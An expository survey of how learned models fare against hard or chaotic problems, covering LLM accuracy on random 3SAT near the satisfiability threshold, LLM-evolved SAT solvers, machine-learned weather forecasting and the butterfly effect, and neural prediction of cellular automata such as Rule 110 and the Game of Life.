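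Disordered proteins don't settle into a fixed shape, so no single predicted structure can describe them. AlphaFold 2 usually gives disordered regions low confidence scores, which makes the score a useful sign of disorder. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts an ordered structure for these regions that doesn't exist. Its developers reduced this problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions to the training data.

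Newer systems predict a range of shapes for each protein. BioEmu, which Lewis and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, was trained on known structures, measurements of protein stability and over 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion. It generates many possible shapes for a protein and estimates how common each one is. The energy differences it predicts between shapes are accurate to about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At body temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of one shape to another by a factor of about five. Here too, the improvement came from a different training target and more suitable data, not from a way around NP-hardness.

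### Where random formulas are hardest

Random logical formulas are a harsher test because they have no evolutionary history for a predictor to exploit. In 3SAT, each clause contains three conditions, at least one of which must hold. An example with three variables is

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c) and (a or not b or not c).

Each clause excludes exactly one of the eight possible assignments. The first excludes the one in which all three variables are false. Five assignments satisfy the formula, including the one in which c is true and a and b are false. Adding the other five possible clauses on these variables would exclude those too, and the formula would have no solution.

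In a random formula with n variables and m clauses, each clause excludes one-eighth of all assignments. The average number of solutions is therefore

2^n · (7/8)^m,

a formula that *BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of reasoning tests, gives in explaining how difficulty varies. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 220,000. Many such formulas have no solution at all, however, because a minority with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average. This ratio, 4.27 clauses per variable, is the threshold beyond which few random formulas have a solution, and the change becomes more abrupt as n grows.

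Most modern solvers work by guessing the value of one variable and deducing which other values that forces. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to try something else. When a formula has few clauses, most guesses lead to a solution, and when it has many, contradictions appear after a few guesses. In between, the solver may make many guesses before it discovers that an early one was wrong. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) shows this pattern for formulas with 75 variables, where the number of guesses made by the solver MiniSat peaks near the threshold.

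### Language models near the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested whether language models show the same pattern. They gave each model formulas with at most ten variables and asked it to find a solution or report that none existed. One version presented the formula as a restaurant order, with each clause describing one person's preferences. For example, someone who likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie is satisfied if the order includes nachos or ratatouille, or leaves out pie.

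GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on formulas with very few or very many clauses, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region in between. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did better in that region than the others did on the easy formulas.

NP-hardness can't explain these failures. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, so a simple program could check them all in a fraction of a second. A more likely explanation is that models can guess the answer from the number of clauses only when there are very few or very many. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may associate long formulas with unsatisfiability. The models other than R1 also did better when a larger fraction of the assignments satisfied the formula, as one would expect if they were partly guessing.

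R1's written reasoning looked more like a solver's. It tried values, worked out their consequences and, after a contradiction, went back to the choice that had caused it. GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back. Most of R1's mistakes were errors in carrying out the search. It sometimes stopped before trying every possibility, considered only 47 of 48 clauses, or kept using a value after abandoning the guess behind it. These mistakes resemble the execution errors on the Tower of Hanoi more than a failure to find a method.

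Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. With 75 variables, most models classified nearly every formula as satisfiable, so they were almost always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and almost always wrong at 5 or more. Only GPT-5 gave this answer steadily less often as the number of clauses grew, though the decline came later and more slowly than it should have.

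To remove the benefit of this bias, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas. They took a formula with no solution and changed or removed a single part to create one with a solution. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" would get half of the formulas right but none of the pairs, while tossing a coin for each formula would get a quarter of the pairs right.

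GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of those runs finished before the time limit, so this figure is much less reliable. Models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20% with 25 or more variables. Their bias towards answering "satisfiable" made them do worse than tossing a coin.

GPT-5 did much better on 2SAT, which has two variables per clause and can be solved in polynomial time, and it remained accurate up to 50 variables. This fits the idea that long searches cause the errors, although 2SAT clauses are also shorter.

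*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that seven publicly available reasoning models could score deceptively well by answering "satisfiable" too often. It therefore required the models to give an actual solution, which a program can check.

These experiments are useful tests of unaided reasoning, but they measure a practical limit of particular models. Ordinary solvers easily handle formulas of these sizes, and MiniSat provided the correct answers for both studies. An agent that can run MiniSat only has to write down the formula correctly.

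### Labels that no efficient generator can supply

Another proposed limit comes from the training data. To learn satisfiability from labelled examples, a network needs many formulas with correct answers, and finding those answers is the hard problem. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove that any polynomial-time generator of labelled examples for an NP-hard problem draws them from an easier subproblem.

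A generator is a program that turns random bits into a labelled formula. Suppose an efficient generator could produce every formula with its correct label. Then for every formula without a solution, some string of bits would make the program output that formula with the label "unsatisfiable". Anyone could check the label by running the program again on the same bits, so the bits would be a short, quickly checkable proof that the formula has no solution.

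Most theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability. This assumption, NP ≠ coNP, is stronger than P ≠ NP. If it is true, every efficient generator leaves out some labelled formulas. Each formula it does produce has a short proof of its label, whether satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and in that sense the subproblem is easier.

A problem that is easier than an NP-hard one can still be hard. For example, whether or not a large number has a prime factor below a given size, the answer has a short proof, but nobody knows an efficient way to find that answer on an ordinary computer. A cryptographer can also produce hard puzzles with known solutions by choosing a secret and publishing its encoded form. Yehuda and colleagues construct one problem for which every efficient generator produces almost only trivial examples, but their theorem doesn't show that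 this happens with satisfiability.

The result is most useful as a warning about benchmark scores. One way to generate random 3SAT formulas with known solutions is to choose an assignment first and keep only the clauses it satisfies. This allows seven of the eight sign patterns for each set of three variables, and any given variable's sign matches the hidden assignment in four of those seven. A variable that is true in that assignment therefore appears without "not" about 57% of the time. A network can score well above chance by learning to count signs, without learning to search.

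In their case study, Yehuda and colleagues examined the NP-hard problem of deciding whether the results of one database query always include all the results of another. Common ways of generating examples produced biased data, which led to overestimates of the models' accuracy. A high score on generated data may therefore reflect biases in the generator, and testing on more examples from the same generator wouldn't reveal this.

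Researchers can avoid the theorem by labelling formulas with a solver, as both studies of language models did. The theorem doesn't cover solvers because they can take exponential time, but this approach works only for formulas the solver can already handle. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) uses another common approach for a small specialised network. In one of its tests, every formula is satisfiable and the network has to find a solution. The network can train on formulas with 40 to 200 variables and then be tested on 3SAT formulas with 200 to 300, and a program can check each answer directly. The test omits the other half of the problem, recognising that no solution exists.

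Yehuda and colleagues conclude that machine learning methods requiring a dense, uniform sample of labelled examples can't solve computationally hard problems. This conclusion doesn't apply to a language model that writes a solver, which doesn't need labelled formulas covering the whole problem because the program it writes can search for solutions.

### Solvers written by language models

The first systems of this kind changed only parts of existing solvers. AutoSAT, by Sun and colleagues, used language models to rewrite the rules of thumb that guide a solver's choices. It beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 collections of test problems and the much stronger solver Kissat on 4. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) reported an 11% better score for Z3, a widely used solver, on a measure that combines speed with a penalty for unsolved problems.

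Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let language models edit whole solvers containing tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, began with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, an annual contest for satisfiability solvers. One Claude model planned each change and another wrote the code. The system then tested the new version on the 2024 contest problems, using 800 processor nodes, and returned the results to the models. It repeated this cycle for 70 rounds.

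Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting versions on the 2025 contest problems, which hadn't been part of this process. The best version solved 347 problems within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 334 for the human-designed winner of that year's contest. The researchers ran both solvers on their own hardware, where the winner solved seven more problems than it had in the official contest. The gain is about 4%, but over one of the best solvers in a field that experts had been improving for decades.

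People supplied much of what made this possible. Agents that began without human-written rules about programming and testing did consistently worse. Automatic checks caught 11 versions that crashed on some problems, four that gave wrong results or invalid proofs, and nine that were much slower than before. Satisfiability is unusually suitable for this kind of trial and error because a solver can print either its proposed solution or a proof that none exists, and a program can check both.

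The organisers of the 2026 SAT Competition created separate categories for solvers that AI systems had written or tuned. According to *Competition Tracks*, these solvers could win their own awards but not the regular prizes, and every solver in the main track had to supply certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers.

The regular results for 2026 show how slowly extra computation extends what solvers can do. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), from a research group that took part, gives the number of problems the leading solver in each track completed. The last column gives the processor time limit for each problem.

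| Track | Processor cores | Time limit | Problems solved | Core-hours per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 | 1.4 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 | 8.9 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 | 44 |

The same solver led the last two tracks, and it solved just one more problem with five times as much processor time. The comparison is imperfect because the machines differed and a search is hard to divide among 800 cores. But it fits the view that Gwern's appeal to greater resources is only a limited answer to exponential growth.

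Better methods can help more because they change which problems are hard in practice. Practical formulas come from tasks such as checking a chip design or planning deliveries, and they contain patterns that a good rule of thumb can exploit. An AI system that finds better rules lets people solve a wider range of formulas. Those rules still don't guarantee a fast solution for every formula, and if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every formula in polynomial time.

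Resolution, the standard way of deriving new clauses, has a limit that doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. A formula can encode the statement that n + 1 pigeons fit in n holes with no two sharing a hole. This is impossible, but in 1985 Haken proved that every resolution proof of the impossibility has exponential length. A solver that relies only on resolution will therefore take exponential time on these formulas, whether a person or a language model wrote its rules of thumb.

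A different kind of reasoning, based on symmetry, removes this obstacle. Swapping two pigeons does not change the problem, so a solver that recognises the symmetry can avoid examining the same arrangement repeatedly under different names. The winner of the 2026 main track combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that detects and uses such symmetries.

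## Weather: what learned models can predict in a chaotic system

Physicists know the main laws that govern the weather, and computers can apply them in hours. Forecasting is hard because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the measured state grow as the forecast runs forward. A satisfiability solver has nearly the opposite difficulty, since it receives its whole problem exactly but must search for a solution. People who argue that no computer can model a complex system often cite the atmosphere as an example.

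### Lorenz's equations and the forecast horizon

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a very simple model of convection, the circulation in a layer of fluid heated from below. In this model x is the speed of the circulation, and y and z describe temperature differences. They change at these rates:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

If x, y and z all start at 1, their rates of change are 0, 26 and about −1.67. After a hundredth of a time unit, the values are about 1, 1.26 and 0.98, and a computer can repeat this calculation indefinitely. The rule is deterministic, but it is nonlinear because it contains the products xz and xy, and two runs that start almost identically soon differ widely. A deterministic system is called chaotic when small differences like these grow exponentially on average.

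Let d₀ be the error in the starting values and L the average rate of growth. While the error is small, its size after time t is about d₀e^(Lt). The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerated size D. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

t = (1/L) ln(D/d₀).

For Lorenz's equations, L is about 0.906. The Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7, is 1/L, or 1.1 time units. Suppose a forecaster tolerates an error of 1 in x, which ranges from about −20 to 20. An initial error of 10^−3 gives a horizon of 7.6 time units, and an initial error of 10^−6 gives 15.2. Measuring a thousand times more precisely only doubles the horizon, and doubling it again would require an initial error of 10^−12.

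This limit comes from measurement, not computing time. Calculating 15 time units takes about 1,500 of the steps above, which is very little computation. Rounding also adds errors, so a computer that keeps 16 digits departs from the true path after about 40 time units, even from a perfect start. Keeping 32 digits roughly doubles that time with modestly more computation, but a faster computer can't supply digits that nobody measured. Chaos therefore limits how far ahead the data can be used to predict, which is a different property from having no computational shortcut.

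A learned model has a second source of error, because it may have learned the rule slightly wrong. Each step then adds a small new error, which grows like an error in the starting values. On a test system with known starting values, the number of Lyapunov times a model stays accurate therefore measures how well it has learned the rule.

### Learned forecasts of test systems

Much of the early work used reservoir computing. The method feeds data into a large network with fixed random connections and trains only the last layer, which turns the network's activity into a prediction. The network then takes each prediction as its next input. A favourite test was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes, among other things, an unstable flame front:

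∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0.

Here u varies along a line as well as in time, so the system has many interacting parts. *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017) reported good predictions for about five Lyapunov times on a modified version of the equation. Pathak, Ott and colleagues applied the method to large chaotic systems in 2018. *Model-free prediction of spatiotemporal dynamical systems with recurrent neural networks* (2019) gives the horizon of the original demonstration as a few Lyapunov times. It also reports that predictions became much worse when one setting, the overall strength of the random connections, was outside a fairly narrow range.

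*Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) compares a standard reservoir with a newer variant. On a line of length 22, the standard version stayed accurate for about 5 Lyapunov times and the new one for about 11. On a line of length 200, where the chaos is more complicated, the figures were about 7 and 9. By the horizon formula, a gain of six Lyapunov times is equivalent to making the initial error about 400 times smaller (e^6), and a gain of two is equivalent to making it about seven times smaller.

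Newer models, such as *Panda* (2025) and *ChaosNexus* (2025), train on many chaotic systems and then predict one they have never seen, given only a short stretch of its past. On a weather benchmark, ChaosNexus made better predictions without any training on weather than rival models did after training on up to 473,000 weather samples. The ChaosNexus paper concludes that the model has acquired a universal understanding of complex dynamics.

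A model may make good short forecasts of a chaotic system without having learned the underlying rule. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda and Chronos-2, a general model for time series, on equations for a food chain. Panda was accurate for several cycles and then diverged from the true path, while Chronos-2 had limited accuracy even at first. *Context parroting* (2025) found that a very crude method beat the pretrained models it tested. The method searches the given data for the passage most like the latest values and copies what came next. The model Chronos did extremely well on Lorenz's equations by using much the same strategy.

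A model that can no longer predict a chaotic system's exact path may still get its long-run statistics right, such as how large the swings are and how often they occur. Researchers call these statistics the system's climate, because someone can likewise know what a typical June is like without knowing the weather on a particular day. The 2017 reservoir seemed to keep the right climate after its predictions had diverged from the true path. The predictions of several pretrained models in *Context parroting* instead drifted quickly towards the average, so their swings became too small.

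### Learned weather forecasts

Conventional forecasting has two stages. A weather centre first combines observations with its previous forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. It then solves the equations of physics forward in time on a grid, using approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. Learned models replace the second stage. They usually train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physical model. Learned forecasting therefore depends on physical modelling for its training data and usually for its starting states.

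GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in its current form in 2023, has about 37 million weights. It uses two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, to predict the state six hours after the second. Repeating this 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. GraphCast's training penalised squared error, which encourages blurred forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's wind will be either 8 or 12 metres per second, with equal probability. Predicting 10 gives an average squared error of 4, whereas predicting 8 gives an average of 8, so training favours predicting 10 even though that wind speed won't occur.

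Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, starts each 12-hour step from random noise and turns it into one plausible state. The ensemble version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) trains on the continuous ranked probability score, in which lower is better:

(average distance from forecast to outcome) − ½ (average distance between two forecasts).

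In the example, always predicting 10 scores 2. If half of an ensemble's members predict 8 and half predict 12, the average distance is 2 between a member and either outcome, and also 2 between two randomly chosen members. The score is the first distance minus half the second, or 2 − 1 = 1, so the training now favours sharp alternatives over their average.

ECMWF runs this ensemble as part of its regular service, as Lang and Magnusson announced in its newsletter in 2025 (cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 2026). Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues summarise the published comparisons in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). They report that learned models have beaten leading physical models on standard measures of accuracy for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Once trained, the learned models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

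How much faster learned models are than physical ones depends on the comparison. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran both on ordinary processors at a similar resolution. A three-day ensemble took 16 processor hours with Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, and 2,900 with ICON, a physical model, or about 180 times as many. The two models' errors in upper-level wind after three days were nearly the same.

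### Forty years of data instead of 10^30

This success contradicts an old argument that nobody could forecast the weather by learning from past weather. Lorenz doubted that it was possible, and one later estimate put the necessary record at about 10^30 years. Both his doubt and the estimate concerned forecasting by analogy, which means finding a past day like today and predicting whatever followed. This is the copying method that worked on Lorenz's three equations, but the data it needs grow exponentially with the number of variables. If a match must be within a tenth of the range in every variable, three independent variables require roughly a thousand past states and twenty require 10^20.

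The estimate applied to one method, not to learning in general. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, point out that a neural network fits a smooth function from one state of the atmosphere to the next, so it doesn't need a close match for the whole globe. It can also use what it has learned from storms in one region to forecast similar storms in another. They think a third reason, which concerns what the training data leave out, is more important.

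### The missing butterfly effect

In Lorenz's three equations, better measurements always lengthen the forecast, though only slowly. The real atmosphere may have a fixed limit on how far ahead it can be predicted, as Lorenz argued in 1969, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose, for example, that an error takes seven days to spread from large weather systems to the whole globe, half as long to reach those systems from the next smaller scale, and half as long again at each scale below that. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which never exceeds 14 days, no matter how small the scale where the error starts. When meteorologists use "butterfly effect" in this strict sense, they mean a limit that better measurements cannot remove.

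Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny errors spread in physical simulations. The errors grow extremely fast where moist air rises and releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours they completely change the pattern of clouds. Waves then carry the differences outwards, and after about two weeks they alter the largest weather patterns.

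In their 2023 experiment, Selz and Craig started ensembles from states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's measurements. In ICON, the differences grew very rapidly in the first few hours. In Pangu-Weather, they grew at the same slow rate as large errors do, and after three days their energy was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If errors always grew at this slow rate, every thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by the same number of days, with no limit.

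With realistic starting errors, the two models roughly agreed. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main limit on forecasts only if forecasters reduced starting errors to between a tenth and a fifth of their current size. A model that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect can therefore still make excellent forecasts today.

In their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig tested six learned models, including GraphCast and GenCast. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, small errors grew quickly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on whether the model ran on a graphics chip or an ordinary processor. The models' size and design made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the cause.

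Chen and colleagues examined four models that generate their own ensembles, including GenCast and the AIFS ensemble. In all four, differences spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. The one hybrid, which combines a physical core with learned components, began with small differences at scales of about 400 kilometres, and these did not grow. The other three already had nearly the maximum spread at that scale, so the test reveals little about how a tiny error would develop in them. Those three also moved energy between small and large scales unrealistically. These results all come from a single starting date, the same one that Selz and Craig used.

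Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the suspicion about training data with another of Lorenz's models, which has 8 slow variables interacting with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design, half to predict the future and half to predict the past. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Tiny errors did grow rapidly in networks trained on all the variables at short intervals, but those networks' forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

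Their explanation is that a network can learn the average influence of small, fast processes without representing those processes, so the rapidly growing errors in them don't carry over to its forecasts. ERA5 leaves out most of these processes. In the model system, errors grew about eight times more slowly in a network trained on the slow variables than in the system itself. This would explain both the absence of the butterfly effect in learned weather models and some of their surprising accuracy.

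It would also explain how a network can run the weather backwards, even though running physical equations backwards fails almost at once. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained such a network on ERA5, and its predictions stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a forecasting network of the same design. The physical equations fail because friction and mixing erase small differences, and reversing those processes makes tiny errors grow extremely fast. The data lack most of the small scales, so the network has much less small-scale error to amplify.

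Pangu-Weather allows a similar comparison because its developers trained separate networks for different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0, but errors in the 1-hour network grew more like the butterfly effect. This is weaker evidence than the model system provides, because the 1-hour network runs 24 times for each day of forecast and its own mistakes have more chances to accumulate. It also produced small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its error growth is the real butterfly effect.

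### Thirty days of skill in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. For past dates, they searched for a starting state from which GraphCast would have predicted the weather that followed. They used gradient descent to adjust the starting state while keeping the network's weights fixed. They began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it three days at a time, each time continuing from the improved state.

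They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error in the ten-day forecasts fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended it to 32 days. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. These forecasts met that standard for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

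Vonich and Hakim argue that the real atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, because the forecasts matched real weather rather than another run of the model. On this view, small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather patterns, and learned models that lack the butterfly effect may omit little that matters.

But that inference is doubtful because GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect. If fast-growing errors at small scales limit real forecasts, a model without them can't show that the limit is absent. GraphCast can follow the observed weather for a month from a suitable starting state because nothing in the model disturbs the forecast as unmeasured clouds might disturb the atmosphere. The match with real weather is still impressive, but Vonich and Hakim used that weather to choose the starting state. They could adjust about 10.8 million numbers, and some of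 the adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting errors in the measurements.

Their check with a second model suggests that many did. The new starting states reduced GraphCast's four-day forecast error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states and uses a finer grid.

Vonich and Hakim later found stronger evidence of this problem in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast's weights separately for each forecast. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, equal to 0.25% of the number of weights in the model, also reduced the ten-day error by 86%, and one with only 1,536 reduced it by 71%. Since changing the model works as well as changing the starting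 state, we can't tell from the improvement alone which was wrong.

They then adjusted both together and accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Averaged over ten days, the benefit of the new starting states fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. Changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections, though the two models could share faults because both trained on ERA5. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain how to interpret the 30-day result, because they can't tell where a meaningful match ends and overfitting begins.

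None of this makes it possible to forecast a month ahead, because the method requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. Measuring the starting state accurately enough also looks hopeless. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so to keep an error tolerable for 27 days, it must start roughly 100 million times smaller than the tolerable limit. Vonich and Hakim encountered the same growth in their calculations. Beyond 14 days, 32-bit numbers were too coarse for the necessary adjustments, so they had to use 64-bit numbers.

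### Extremes absent from the training data

Average accuracy depends mostly on ordinary weather, but forecasters care most about rare disasters. Meteorologists call an extreme event a "gray swan" if it is physically plausible but absent from the historical record. A physical model applies the same equations to a gray swan as to any other event, whereas a learned model has to extrapolate from its training examples. The protein predictors failed at this kind of extrapolation when binding sites were altered.

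Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of learned weather models. They cite tests by Sun and colleagues on tropical cyclones outside the range of the training data, and work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which physical models beat learned ones on record-breaking extremes. These results are consistent with blurring, which makes models trained on squared error tend to underestimate strong wind and heavy rain, but blurring can't be the only cause of the failures if the training data contain no similar event.

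However, a storm that is unprecedented only in its location is an easier test than one stronger than any in the training set. The rain that fell on Dubai in April 2024 was unprecedented there, but other regions had experienced similar weather. In a second study, Sun and colleagues found that learned models could use such events elsewhere to predict a local record.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradients to create extreme storms. They made small changes to a weather model's starting state for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the model produced a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the east coast of the United States in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, so it was considerably more intense. They found similar outcomes for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Emergency planners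 could use such examples, but producing an extreme storm in a model is easier than forecasting one. It doesn't show that the atmosphere could produce that storm, or that the model would forecast it correctly if it did.

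## Cellular automata: whether a learner can find shortcuts through a computation

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at the same time, step after step. Every cell follows the same rule, and its next value depends only on the cell and its neighbours. Unlike the atmosphere, whose exact state forecasters never know, a cellular automaton has a state and a rule that can both be known exactly. Running the rule always gives the correct later state eventually, so the question is whether a learner can predict that state with much less work.

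Elementary cellular automata, the simplest kind, have one row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two nearest neighbours, so a rule is a table with 2^3 = 8 entries, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram ran all of them on a computer in the early 1980s and numbered each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
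|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes the exclusive or (XOR) of its two neighbours. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts Rule 110 almost as briefly: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1, the two rules give these rows:

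| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000110000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001110000 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011010000 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 111110000 |

### Learning the rule and predicting its consequences

A learner can easily find the rule from examples. A random row of 100 cells almost certainly contains all eight combinations of three neighboring cells, so a single update reveals the whole rule table.

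The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, has a larger table. Its cells lie on a two-dimensional grid and are either live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The table has 2^9 = 512 entries, one for each possible 3 × 3 block. *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues, 2019) treated every cell as a separate training example. A look-up table, a decision tree and a neural network could each learn the rule perfectly from a few steps of the whole board.

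Predicting the state many steps ahead without running the rule can be much harder. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no way of finding its outcome is much shorter than running it. *Can AI Solve Science?* (Wolfram, 2024) bases this idea on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to the principle, a system and anyone trying to predict it are both doing computations, and the predictor's is at most as sophisticated as the system's, so the predictor cannot systematically find the outcome in fewer steps. The principle is a broad hypothesis, not a theorem, and some rules that produce intricate patterns do have shortcuts.

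### A shortcut for Rule 90

Let xᵢ be the starting value of cell i. After one step of Rule 90, the cell's value is xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁, modulo 2. After two steps it is

(xᵢ₋₂ + xᵢ) + (xᵢ + xᵢ₊₂) = xᵢ₋₂ + xᵢ₊₂,

because the two copies of xᵢ cancel. Two steps of the rule therefore have the same effect as one step with neighbours two places away. Repeating the argument doubles the distance each time, so after 2^k steps a cell is the XOR of the two starting cells 2^k places to either side.

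Any other number of steps is a sum of powers of 2. A million is the sum of seven of them, so a cell's value after a million steps is the XOR of 2^7 = 128 starting cells. Running the rule to find that one value would take about 10^12 cell updates.

A network trained only on starting and final rows might not discover this shortcut. After 32 steps, each cell is the XOR of two starting cells. After 31 steps (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1), it is the parity of 32 starting cells, and large parities are hard to learn by gradient descent. A network might therefore learn to predict 32 steps ahead but fail at 31, so a failed training run does not show that a process is irreducible.

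### What P-completeness proves about Rule 110

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110, and there is good evidence against a very fast one. Cook proved that the rule can simulate any Turing machine if the starting row encodes the machine and its tape. People assumed that this took exponential time, but Neary and Woods showed that polynomial time is enough. Their survey *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete, where t counts towards the size of the input. Most theorists therefore believe that a polynomial number of processors could not always make the prediction in time that grows only as a power of log t.

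The theorem does not fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that anyone predicting Rule 110 must simulate every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". It relies on an unproven assumption, and it concerns worst-case starting rows, so typical rows could be easier to predict. It also allows smaller savings, such as a method that predicts t steps with only √t successive operations, which would reduce a million steps to a thousand. For lattice gases, which model a fluid as particles hopping on a grid, *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* uses a stricter theory to argue that even a parallel computer needs at least about √t steps, though that result also depends on an unproven assumption.

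*Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata that take n^k steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine. Predicting them is still P-complete, but anyone who recognised the machine in the starting row could run it directly and skip nearly all of the automaton's steps.

A learner can also use memory to save time. For any elementary rule, a table can list the states of the middle 6 cells after 6 steps for every possible block of 18 cells. With 2^18 = 262,144 entries, it advances 6 cells by 6 steps in one look-up. The saving is limited, because a table that advances 12 cells by 12 steps needs the square of that number of entries.

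### Training networks on the Game of Life

Even one step of the Game of Life can be difficult for a neural network to learn when it sees the whole board at once. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, designed a convolutional network with 25 weights and found values by hand that compute the rule perfectly. They then trained 64 networks of this design from random weights on a million random 32 × 32 boards, and only three learned the rule.

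When Springer and Kenyon made the network three times as wide, more than half of the runs succeeded. Predicting two steps ahead that reliably required four times the minimum width for the task. For three, four or five steps, even 24 times the minimum was not enough. Success also depended on small details of the starting weights. When they took the initial weights of a successful network and reversed the sign of one, about a fifth of the new training runs failed.

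They explain these results with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that training often succeeds because a small part of a large network happens to start with suitable weights. A network of triple width contains 45 networks of the minimal design, so it has many more chances of containing one that starts with suitable weights.

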